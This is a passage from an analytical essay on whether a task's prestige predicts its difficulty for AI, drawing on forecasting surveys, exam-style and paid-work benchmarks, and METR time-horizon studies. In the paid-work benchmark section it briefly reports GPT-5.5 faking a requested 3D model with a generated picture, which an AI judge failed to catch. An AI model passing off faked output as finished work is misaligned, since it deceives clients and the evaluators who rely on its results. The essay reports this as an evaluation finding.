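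Investment explains some of the rest. To exclude its effect, the surveys defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year "if they chose to", but graders can see only what labs chose to do. AI may have been able to beat people at Angry Birds for years without anyone spending the money to prove it. If so, the forecast was better than it looks.

AI labs may invest more in high-status tasks. A company would get far more headlines for proving the Riemann hypothesis than for mastering Angry Birds. If labs put their best people and most of their computing power into prestigious problems, AI will solve those problems sooner than forecasters expect, unless the forecasters allow for the extra investment. The forecasters' errors would then line up with status because the labs cared about it, even if the forecasters never thought about it.

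Computers can also check mathematical proofs, which helps AI learn mathematics. Forecasters who overlooked this would have been too pessimistic about mathematics for reasons unrelated to prestige. Writing a bestselling novel is prestigious too, but no computer can check whether a chapter is good, and AI is not known to have written a bestseller.

### What people expect now

Recent surveys show large disagreements about what AI will do next, but they don't test whether status is the cause. For *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic asked its staff and US adults whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected it, compared with 39 percent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

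The public's doubts could equally well come from awe at Nobel prizes, from knowing that such discoveries are hard for people, or from not having followed how quickly AI has improved. Anthropic's staff have reasons to believe in their own product. Both groups answered in August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann announcements, so the public might be less doubtful now.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The question groups lawyers with call-centre workers, so the answers don't show which job forecasters think is harder for AI. Asking about each occupation separately, and including some physical ones, could show whether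 forecasters still give later dates for higher-status occupations now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

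## Do AI benchmarks favour prestigious tasks?

The best-known AI benchmarks favour prestigious tasks, partly because exams are easy to mark and partly because researchers keep running out of questions that AI gets wrong. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Its designers can check whether a task is hard for AI by giving it to a model, so status is more likely to affect which tasks they think are worth testing than how hard they think those tasks are. It probably had that effect when early researchers chose chess.

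### Exams written for people

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. That percentile seems to be based on a sitting where many test takers had already failed the exam. The researcher Eric Martínez later estimated that GPT-4 would have scored at about the 48th percentile among people who passed.

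Evaluators also use medical licensing exams, on which the best models now answer nearly every question correctly, and mathematical olympiad problems. Olympiads are practical to use because each year brings new problems that earlier models can't have seen in training, and because the medal boundaries show how a model compares with the best students.

MMLU is the multiple-choice test that forecasters were too cautious about in 2022. Its designers had students collect questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam. The subjects include professional law, medicine, accounting and psychology, but no trade such as plumbing.

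GPQA, from 2023, consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had doctorates or were studying for them. Experts in a question's subject scored 65 percent, while skilled people from other fields scored 34 percent, even with web access and more than half an hour per question. The designers wanted difficult questions for a reason unrelated to prestige. They wanted to study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do, so they needed questions that experts can answer and other people can't look up.

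Humanity's Last Exam followed in early 2025, after models had begun to score above 90 percent on popular tests such as MMLU. Its organisers offered up to thousands of dollars per question. According to the Belgian university VUB, questions had to be at the level of a doctoral student or higher, and the organisers accepted 3,000 of the more than 70,000 submitted. They rejected any question that a leading model could already answer, as the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) explains. GPT-4o therefore scored only 2.7 percent at first. By early 2026, the best models were struggling to get past 50 percent, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

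SciTechDaily quotes a contributor who wrote 73 of the 2,500 public questions: "Benchmarks provide the foundation for measuring progress and identifying risks." That is a good reason to have benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why the questions should be at doctoral level.

### What "PhD-level" describes

In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had beaten people with doctorates on GPQA. It warned that this didn't make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects, only better at some of the problems a PhD would be expected to solve. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a broader claim, comparing using the model to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

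The phrase "PhD-level" conveys prestige as well as difficulty, though people earn doctorates by doing years of original research, not by answering multiple-choice questions. Researchers could test whether the prestige matters by telling some people that a model can answer "PhD-level science questions" and others that it can answer science questions that two-thirds of well-educated people get wrong. If the first group expected more of the model on other tasks, the reference to a PhD would be conveying more than difficulty.

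### Prestige, difficulty or easy marking?

Ease of marking is probably the main reason benchmarks favour some tasks over others. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. In 81.3 percent of them, the designers scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match with the right one, and 38.2 percent drew on human exams or other existing sources. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.

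Many of these benchmarks use tasks with no prestige, such as solving school arithmetic problems, finding a route on a simple map, and working out what the people in an invented conversation believe. The impression that AI evaluation is all law and physics comes partly from which results companies announce and newspapers report.

The search for difficult questions explains why evaluators moved from school exams to doctoral ones, but not why they wanted academic questions at all. Models also fail questions that a child could answer, and those can be just as easy to mark. For example, one question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. So the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam must have wanted more than questions that are easy to mark and that AI gets wrong. They may have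 wanted prestige, but they may also have thought that doctoral-level knowledge matters more than counting mugs, since an AI that has it could speed up research or help someone make a weapon.

Trade exams could help separate prestige from the other motives. American electricians also take multiple-choice licensing exams, whose answers are as easy to mark as the bar exam's. Researchers could count how often benchmarks use exams from different occupations, then adjust for failure rates and the number of free practice questions. If designers still used law and medicine far more often, both prestige and familiarity would be likelier explanations. Familiarity could matter because benchmark designers mostly come from universities and know more lawyers than electricians.

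A survey could control for familiarity better. Researchers could show benchmark designers descriptions of unfamiliar exams that have the same format, cost and failure rate but differ in the status of the occupation, and ask which they would include in a benchmark. Nobody seems to have run either study.

As with chess, a preference for prestigious exams wouldn't show that designers misjudge how hard those exams are for AI.

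### From passing the exam to doing the job

When an AI system passes the bar exam, people may conclude that it can do a lawyer's job and can certainly do anything simpler. Whether the first conclusion is justified depends on the exam's construct validity, which is how well a score serves as evidence of what the exam is supposed to measure.

The bar exam has some validity for people because law graduates have many skills that it doesn't test. They can notice that a page is missing, remember what the client said yesterday and ask when an instruction makes no sense. Examiners leave these skills out because nearly every candidate has them, and a question that everyone gets right doesn't help to decide who should pass. A language model may lack any of these skills, so the same score is weaker evidence that it can do a lawyer's job.

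Bean and colleagues give a similar example from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Students can't use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score therefore doesn't show how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. Human exams also rarely include the same question in several wordings, although small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

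Researchers can check a benchmark's validity by comparing its results with those of other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 preprint, describes the two standard requirements. Models that do well on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning should also do well on others (convergent validity), and scores on these benchmarks should agree less closely with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If a law exam ranked models exactly as a chemistry exam did, an employer could learn little about a model's legal ability in particular from its law score.

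Only 53.4 percent of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Humanity's Last Exam is a limited guide to work in general, because 41 percent of it is mathematics. The University of Sydney points out that it is almost no help in judging which model is best for customer service or project management.

Publicity about AI passing elite exams could weaken one half of the status heuristic and strengthen the other. Someone who reads that AI has passed the bar exam has less reason to think it can't do legal work. But if they also assume that an AI capable of legal work can do any lower-status work, they will expect even more of it there.

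### Counting coffee mugs

Humanity's First Exam tests whether AI can do simpler tasks. Kelly and colleagues at Google looked at embarrassing AI mistakes shared on social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. At least one of five models had to fail each question at least once in four tries. The question also had to be simple to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and shocking for a leading model to get wrong. Four people then tried each question with only pen and paper, and the researchers kept it only if at least three succeeded. After further checks, they had 136 questions, each with three close variants, for a total of 544.

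The researchers tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. They also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried a question and each of its variants four times. By this measure, the best five averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

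If mistakes were random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual drop is smaller because a model's mistakes tend to fall on the same few questions.

People got 90.8 percent of the main questions right, so the best models did better on a single try than the people for whom the questions were supposed to be easy. If people's mistakes were random, a person would get 16 out of 16 answers right only 21 percent of the time. But the mistakes may not be random, and Kelly and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same question repeatedly, so we don't know how consistent people would be.

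Someone who assumes that a system capable of advanced mathematics can count mugs will therefore usually be right. The designers chose these questions because models had failed them, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the designers had finished collecting. The best models presumably do better on ordinary easy questions. The designers also required the failures to be shocking, and a wrong answer is shocking only to someone who expected better, so they were looking for the mistakes that people are least likely to predict.

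Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The models mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. This is partly because 58 percent of the questions came with a picture, but the models also seem to be weak at interpreting pictures. When Kelly and colleagues compared 19 types of question, the types that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. *HumanSightBench*, another benchmark from November 2026, also found consistent weaknesses using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

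Many low-status jobs require workers to spot things, such as a stain on a sheet or a box hidden behind another. Professional exams hardly test this skill, so passing many of them is little evidence that an AI has it.

### Testing AI on paid work

Some newer benchmarks use work that people are paid to do. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) contrast their tasks with academic-style tests that "focus on reasoning difficulty". They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Among occupations whose tasks were at least 60 percent digital, they chose about five from each sector with the largest total pay. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

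The Remote Labor Index instead tests AI on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the two organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam. The projects include product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. The AI succeeds if its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it.

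Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare these two with APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

| Benchmark | Average time for a person | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 4% |

These scores are old. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index to 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since.

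Claude Opus 4.6 had the best February score on both APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. It scored much higher on the banking and corporate law work in APEX-Agents than on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which paid a little over $20 an hour on average. Someone judging by status would have expected the opposite. But the scores aren't really comparable, because an AI marks APEX-Agents answers against a list of facts, while people judge the whole product on the Remote Labor Index.

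The freelance projects also take people much longer, but that may not be why AI fails them. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on the index did not fall as projects got longer. A likelier reason is that most of the projects are visual, while about 90 percent of APEX-Agents tasks call for a written answer.

This work is slow to mark and hard to mark automatically, which helps explain why evaluators like exams. Each GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, after adjusting it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that it was supposed to model in 3D. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect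 the 3D file, which AI judges often can't do reliably.

### Does choosing by wages bring status back in?

Choosing occupations by wages only partly reintroduces status, and how much depends on whose wages are counted. GDPval uses the total pay of everyone in an occupation, so a large, badly paid occupation can rank above a small, well-paid one. For example, two million people earning $35,000 each make $70 billion in total, while 400,000 people earning $150,000 each make $60 billion. GDPval therefore includes customer service representatives as well as lawyers.

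The requirement that work be mostly digital probably excludes more low-status jobs than the wage rule does. It rules out cleaners regardless of their combined earnings. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out physical work and work that involves dealing directly with clients, such as tutoring. The designers had practical reasons for these choices, since it is much harder to test 18 models on cleaning a hotel room than on filling in a spreadsheet. But someone who follows only these benchmarks will learn a lot about how well AI does office work and almost nothing about how well it cleans.

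The three professions in APEX-Agents look more like they were chosen for status, because they are known for high pay per worker. But a designer who cared only about money could have chosen them too. An hour of a corporate lawyer's time costs far more than an hour of a clerk's, so a company will pay more for an AI that saves it. Because pay and prestige go together, researchers who want to know whether prestige also matters would have to compare occupations with similar pay and see whether designers choose the more respected ones more often.

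Status can also affect a benchmark when evaluators add up the results. The Remote Labor Index has a second measure, the total price of the projects an AI completes, and GDPval values each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's typical hourly wage. Suppose one AI can do ten hours of legal work at $70 an hour, and another can do 25 hours of clerical work at $20 an hour. The first AI's work is worth $700 and the second's $500, although the second AI would rank higher if evaluators counted hours instead.

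## What predicts AI difficulty better than status?

Status probably predicts AI difficulty less well than the features of a task that affect how easily a machine can learn it, such as whether a computer can check the answers. How long a task takes people is also a good guide, but mainly among tasks of the same kind. Nobody seems to have tested these predictors against status on the same set of tasks, so the case for them rests on how AI systems learn and which tasks they have mastered so far.

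### How a task's features affect training

A modern AI system usually learns in two stages. It first learns from examples, such as text from the internet. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well.

Practice improves an AI system far more when its answers can be checked quickly. Suppose a system solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. A computer that can check the attempts will soon find the one that worked, and the system can learn from it, but a lawyer who needs an hour to check each attempt could take 1,000 hours to find it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. AI companies had also chosen to focus on those subjects, so quick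 checking may explain only part of the speed-up.

Fixed rules help because a computer can then simulate the task exactly. A chess program, for example, can do all its practice in simulation. Simulated bed sheets don't crease or slip quite like real ones, so a robot that has practised on them may still fumble in a hotel. Practising on real sheets is slow, and the robot may tear them.

Having many examples matters most in the first stage. People have written an enormous amount about law but almost nothing about how hard to pull a fitted sheet. If prestigious professions generally write more down, AI has more examples of their work to learn from, so people who expect high-status tasks to be harder for AI will tend to be wrong.

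Long tasks are harder for AI because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 10 steps without a mistake 90 percent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 percent of the time. Long tasks also give a system less to learn from, since it may get a single score after hours of work.

Whether AI can do a task depends partly on how often it can acceptably fail. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time at software tasks that take people 59 minutes, and 80 percent of the time at tasks that take them about 15 minutes.

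### Two older rules

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people at routine tasks, meaning those that a programmer can spell out in explicit rules, such as sorting parts or keeping accounts. They expected computers to assist people with non-routine mental work, such as legal writing and medical diagnosis, and to make little difference to non-routine manual work, such as cleaning and truck driving.

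This was already an improvement on status, because it predicted that computers could do neither the lawyer's work nor the cleaner's. But language models have overturned its main assumption, since they learned to draft contracts from examples without anyone writing down the rules. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that Frey and Osborne made the same assumption in 2013, when they wrote that computers do well at problems whose success is easy to measure. Clear measures of success still help, but now because a system can practise against them, not because a programmer needs them to write rules. The prediction about cleaning has held up, while driverless trucks are starting to undermine the one about driving.

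In 2017, Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell published a newer rule, a list of eight things that make a task suitable for machine learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later expanded it into the 23-item checklist they used to score occupations.

| What made a task suitable in 2017 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Weaker: chatbots cope with vague requests |
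| Many digital examples | Still matters |
| Clear feedback on success | Still matters, perhaps more than before |
| No long reasoning or common sense | Overturned for reasoning: AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| No need to explain the answer | Mostly overturned, though a model's explanation may not match how it got the answer |
| Tolerance for error, and no need for provably correct answers | Half overturned: errors still matter, but proof is now a strength |
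| A task that changes slowly | Weaker: models can look up new information |
| No dexterity or mobility | Mostly still holds |

The items that have held up best are about what a system can learn from, while those that have failed mostly describe what the software of 2017 was bad at. Erdil thinks people often make this mistake because they assume that future AI will be a better version of current AI, and so they miss abilities that current systems lack altogether. In 2016, the researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text.

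### Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox

Moravec thought that seeing and moving are hard for machines because evolution has had so long to improve them in animals. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age doesn't fully explain its difficulty. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Natural selection improves a skill only if being better at it helps an animal survive and reproduce, and communicating well is of little use when every other animal communicates badly. Seeing and moving are both old and valuable, so people have excellent built-in methods for learning them.

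Genes can't contain the skills themselves. By Erdil's estimate, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. So evolution can only have shaped the brain's design and how it learns, and each person still has to learn from experience. An AI with a worse way of learning can make up for it with far more examples than anyone sees in a lifetime. Erdil therefore expects AI to master a task sooner if evolution has hardly adapted the brain to it and examples are plentiful.

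Erdil also explains why this order surprises people. They think a task is hard if the best people are much better at it than the average person. People differ little in skills shaped by evolution, such as walking, so those skills seem easier than chess. One reader of the essay objected that Olympic gymnasts move far better than the rest of us. Another replied that running, unlike gymnastics, is an ancient skill, and that the fastest marathon runner takes about two hours to finish a course that an ordinary person can walk in nine.

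Erdil doesn't discuss status. People tend to admire those who are far better than everyone else at something, and if that leads them to respect most the skills that evolution has shaped least, status will often be a misleading guide to what is hard for AI. Surgery is an exception, since it has high status and Erdil expects it to resist automation, along with plumbing and car repair.

Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would manage abstract mathematics, software engineering and novel writing before jobs that need dexterity. These predictions have done fairly well. Mathematics and software have gone as predicted, though AI isn't known to have written a bestseller. Vision fits Erdil's reasoning less well, because it evolved long ago and is valuable, which should make it hard for AI. Yet Erdil says software matched people at outlining objects in photographs in the 2010s, before AI could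 chat fluently. Researchers had collected huge numbers of labelled photographs by then, so data may have mattered more than evolution. But most of the models' mistakes on Humanity's First Exam were still errors of perception.

### How long the task takes people

METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being fast. For most tasks, they took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. AI systems then tried the same tasks.

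A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it should succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the AI works. The formula for the chance of success is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

where h is the model's horizon, t is how long the task takes a person, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon should therefore succeed about 77 percent of the time on 15-minute tasks and 23 percent of the time on four-hour ones.

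Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time a task takes people explained about 83 percent of the variation in models' average success. The relationship is looser for individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

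The time a task takes people is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

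The horizon depends on whose time METR uses. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some problems from METR's own software as the people who maintained it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The speed at which horizons double was much more stable, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

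Horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and have grown quickly since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

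Models remained weaker at tasks that are hard to score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results support using human difficulty as a cue within software work, as long as the tasks are similar in other ways. Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 "messy" features each task had, such as real-time coordination or a limited resource. Each extra feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length predicted. Everyday work is messier than these tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that estimates of the 80 percent success horizon based on METR's chart were 33 times as long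 as the horizon OpenAI found for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Comparing different kinds of work

Human time is much less useful for comparing different kinds of work, because a model can have a long horizon in one and a short horizon in another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that models' horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and reasoning. Suppose a model's horizon is 100 minutes for programming and 2 minutes for using a computer by sight. With β at 0.6, it would succeed at 61 percent of one-hour programming tasks but only 31 percent of five-minute visual computer tasks. Someone who went by human time would expect the five-minute tasks to be easier.

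AI has since become much better at computer chores, so the gap may be smaller now. Length also hardly matters for some tasks. METR found that models did almost as well at questions about long videos as about short ones, probably because answering questions about a longer video doesn't take more steps.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the US economy. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. When a task took people ten times as long, the models' success rate fell by about 7 percentage points from the average of 60 percent. On METR's software tasks, the same increase would cut success from 60 percent to about 17 percent. In around half of the job groups, task length made no significant difference. But the workers estimated the times themselves,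 and rough estimates can make length look less important than it is.

This study also includes a result that supports using status as a predictor. Models did worst at legal tasks, succeeding 49.8 percent of the time, and best at tasks from installation, maintenance and repair jobs, at 69 percent. Someone who expected AI to find higher-status work harder would have ranked these two correctly. Lawyers may be stricter markers than mechanics, and the study left out purely physical work, which is most of what makes a mechanic's job hard for a machine. But status could be a better cue among text-based tasks than across all work.

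Pay, which correlates with status, predicted AI difficulty poorly in a narrower test. METR reports that OpenAI's o1 model was not significantly more or less likely to succeed at higher-priced freelance programming jobs.

### Reading a scan and cleaning a hotel room

Rating two tasks feature by feature shows how this approach differs from judging by status. Each score in the table is a rough judgement from 0 to 2, where 2 is most favourable to AI.

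| Feature | Looking for a tumour on a scan | Cleaning a hotel room |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | 1: a biopsy can settle it, but takes time | 1: a supervisor can see the result, but has to visit |
| Fixed rules | 1: standard images, but no written rule for spotting every tumour | 1: a standard checklist, but guests leave different things behind |
| Training data | 2: hospitals store huge numbers of scans with reports | 0: few recordings of the movements and forces involved |
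| Length | 2: minutes | 1: about half an hour |
| Physical contact | 2: none | 0: constant |
| Tolerance for error | 0: a missed tumour can be fatal | 2: most mistakes mean a second visit |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

The features suggest that reading the scan is easier for AI than cleaning a hotel room, while someone judging by status would expect the opposite. Current systems fit the first prediction better. US regulators have cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, though doctors usually stay in charge, and no robot is known to clean unfamiliar hotel rooms unaided.

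Reading a scan seems harder for humans than cleaning a room if difficulty is measured by training, but easier if it is measured by time. Radiologists train for years, yet they can read a scan in less time than it takes to clean a room. Anyone who uses human difficulty to predict AI difficulty therefore has to choose between the two measures.

The totals also depend on giving each feature equal weight. If tolerance for error counted three times as much, the hotel room would score higher, 9 points to 8. Anyone who fills in such a table in 2026 already knows how AI has done on both tasks, which makes it easy to choose scores that fit. A fair test would have people rate dozens of tasks before AI attempts them, then check how well the totals, status ratings and human difficulty each predicted the results.

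### Ways to make better guesses

Researchers don't seem to have tested any remedy specifically against the status heuristic. The simplest is to split jobs into tasks, so that people have to think about what a lawyer does all day. This can change the answers a lot. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid Frey and Osborne's estimate using workers' own reports of their tasks, and the share of US jobs at high risk fell from 47 percent to 9 percent, though the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

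Hiding the job title before people rate a task should reduce the influence of status more directly. The closest existing test is Dreyfuss and Raux's "black box" experiment, which hid an AI's human-like features rather than a task's status. Job titles also carry useful information about the task, so raters should still get that information in another form. For example, people rating the task of checking a document should see how long it is and how serious a mistake would be, but not whether a lawyer or a clerk does the work.

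Fixed rubrics make raters consider the same features for every task. Researchers have tested some of these rubrics, and METR's count of messy features helped to predict AI's results. But different exposure rubrics agree poorly with one another, and rubrics can go out of date quickly, as the 2017 list of suitable tasks did. A rubric's designers can also be wrong about whether a feature makes a task easier or harder for AI. Eloundou and colleagues assumed that tasks requiring scientific skills would be hard for language models. Erdil argued in 2025 that this requirement was a reason to expect AI to automate a task, because people have not evolved a special talent for science. AI's results in mathematics since then favour Erdil's view.

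Outside AI, the accuracy of people's past forecasts is a good guide to who will forecast well, and researchers use it to identify superforecasters. But superforecasters badly underestimated AI at the Mathematical Olympiad, perhaps because few of their earlier questions had been about AI.

Forecasters can also judge their own predictions too early. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest software time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a model had reached around 12 hours, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original guess, but METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

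### Preparing instead of predicting

Narayanan criticizes Moravec's paradox and most other forecasts of AI's abilities. He thinks people should put less effort into predicting breakthroughs and more into adapting to technology that is clearly on its way. New inventions spread slowly. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan says there was little reason to doubt that they would eventually work. Governments could have used that time to plan for drivers who would lose their jobs, but people are only now reacting, in some cases by pushing for bans.

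Mertens and colleagues' results give this argument some support. On text-based tasks that take people about 90 minutes, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in mid-2024 to over 70 percent in late 2025, with similar gains on shorter and longer tasks. If AI improves at most tasks gradually, workers have a chance to notice before it can do their job.

But saying that there was little reason to doubt self-driving cars is a prediction about capability, and an easier one to make now than 15 years ago. Electricity also spread slowly because owners had to redesign their factories, whereas an office can switch to a better language model in an afternoon. Some decisions can't wait for the technology. Becoming a radiologist in the US takes more than a decade from the start of university, so students have to guess what AI will be able to do by the time they qualify. Those who chose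 another career because of Hinton's warning in 2016 would otherwise be finishing their radiology training about now, and hospitals are still hiring radiologists.
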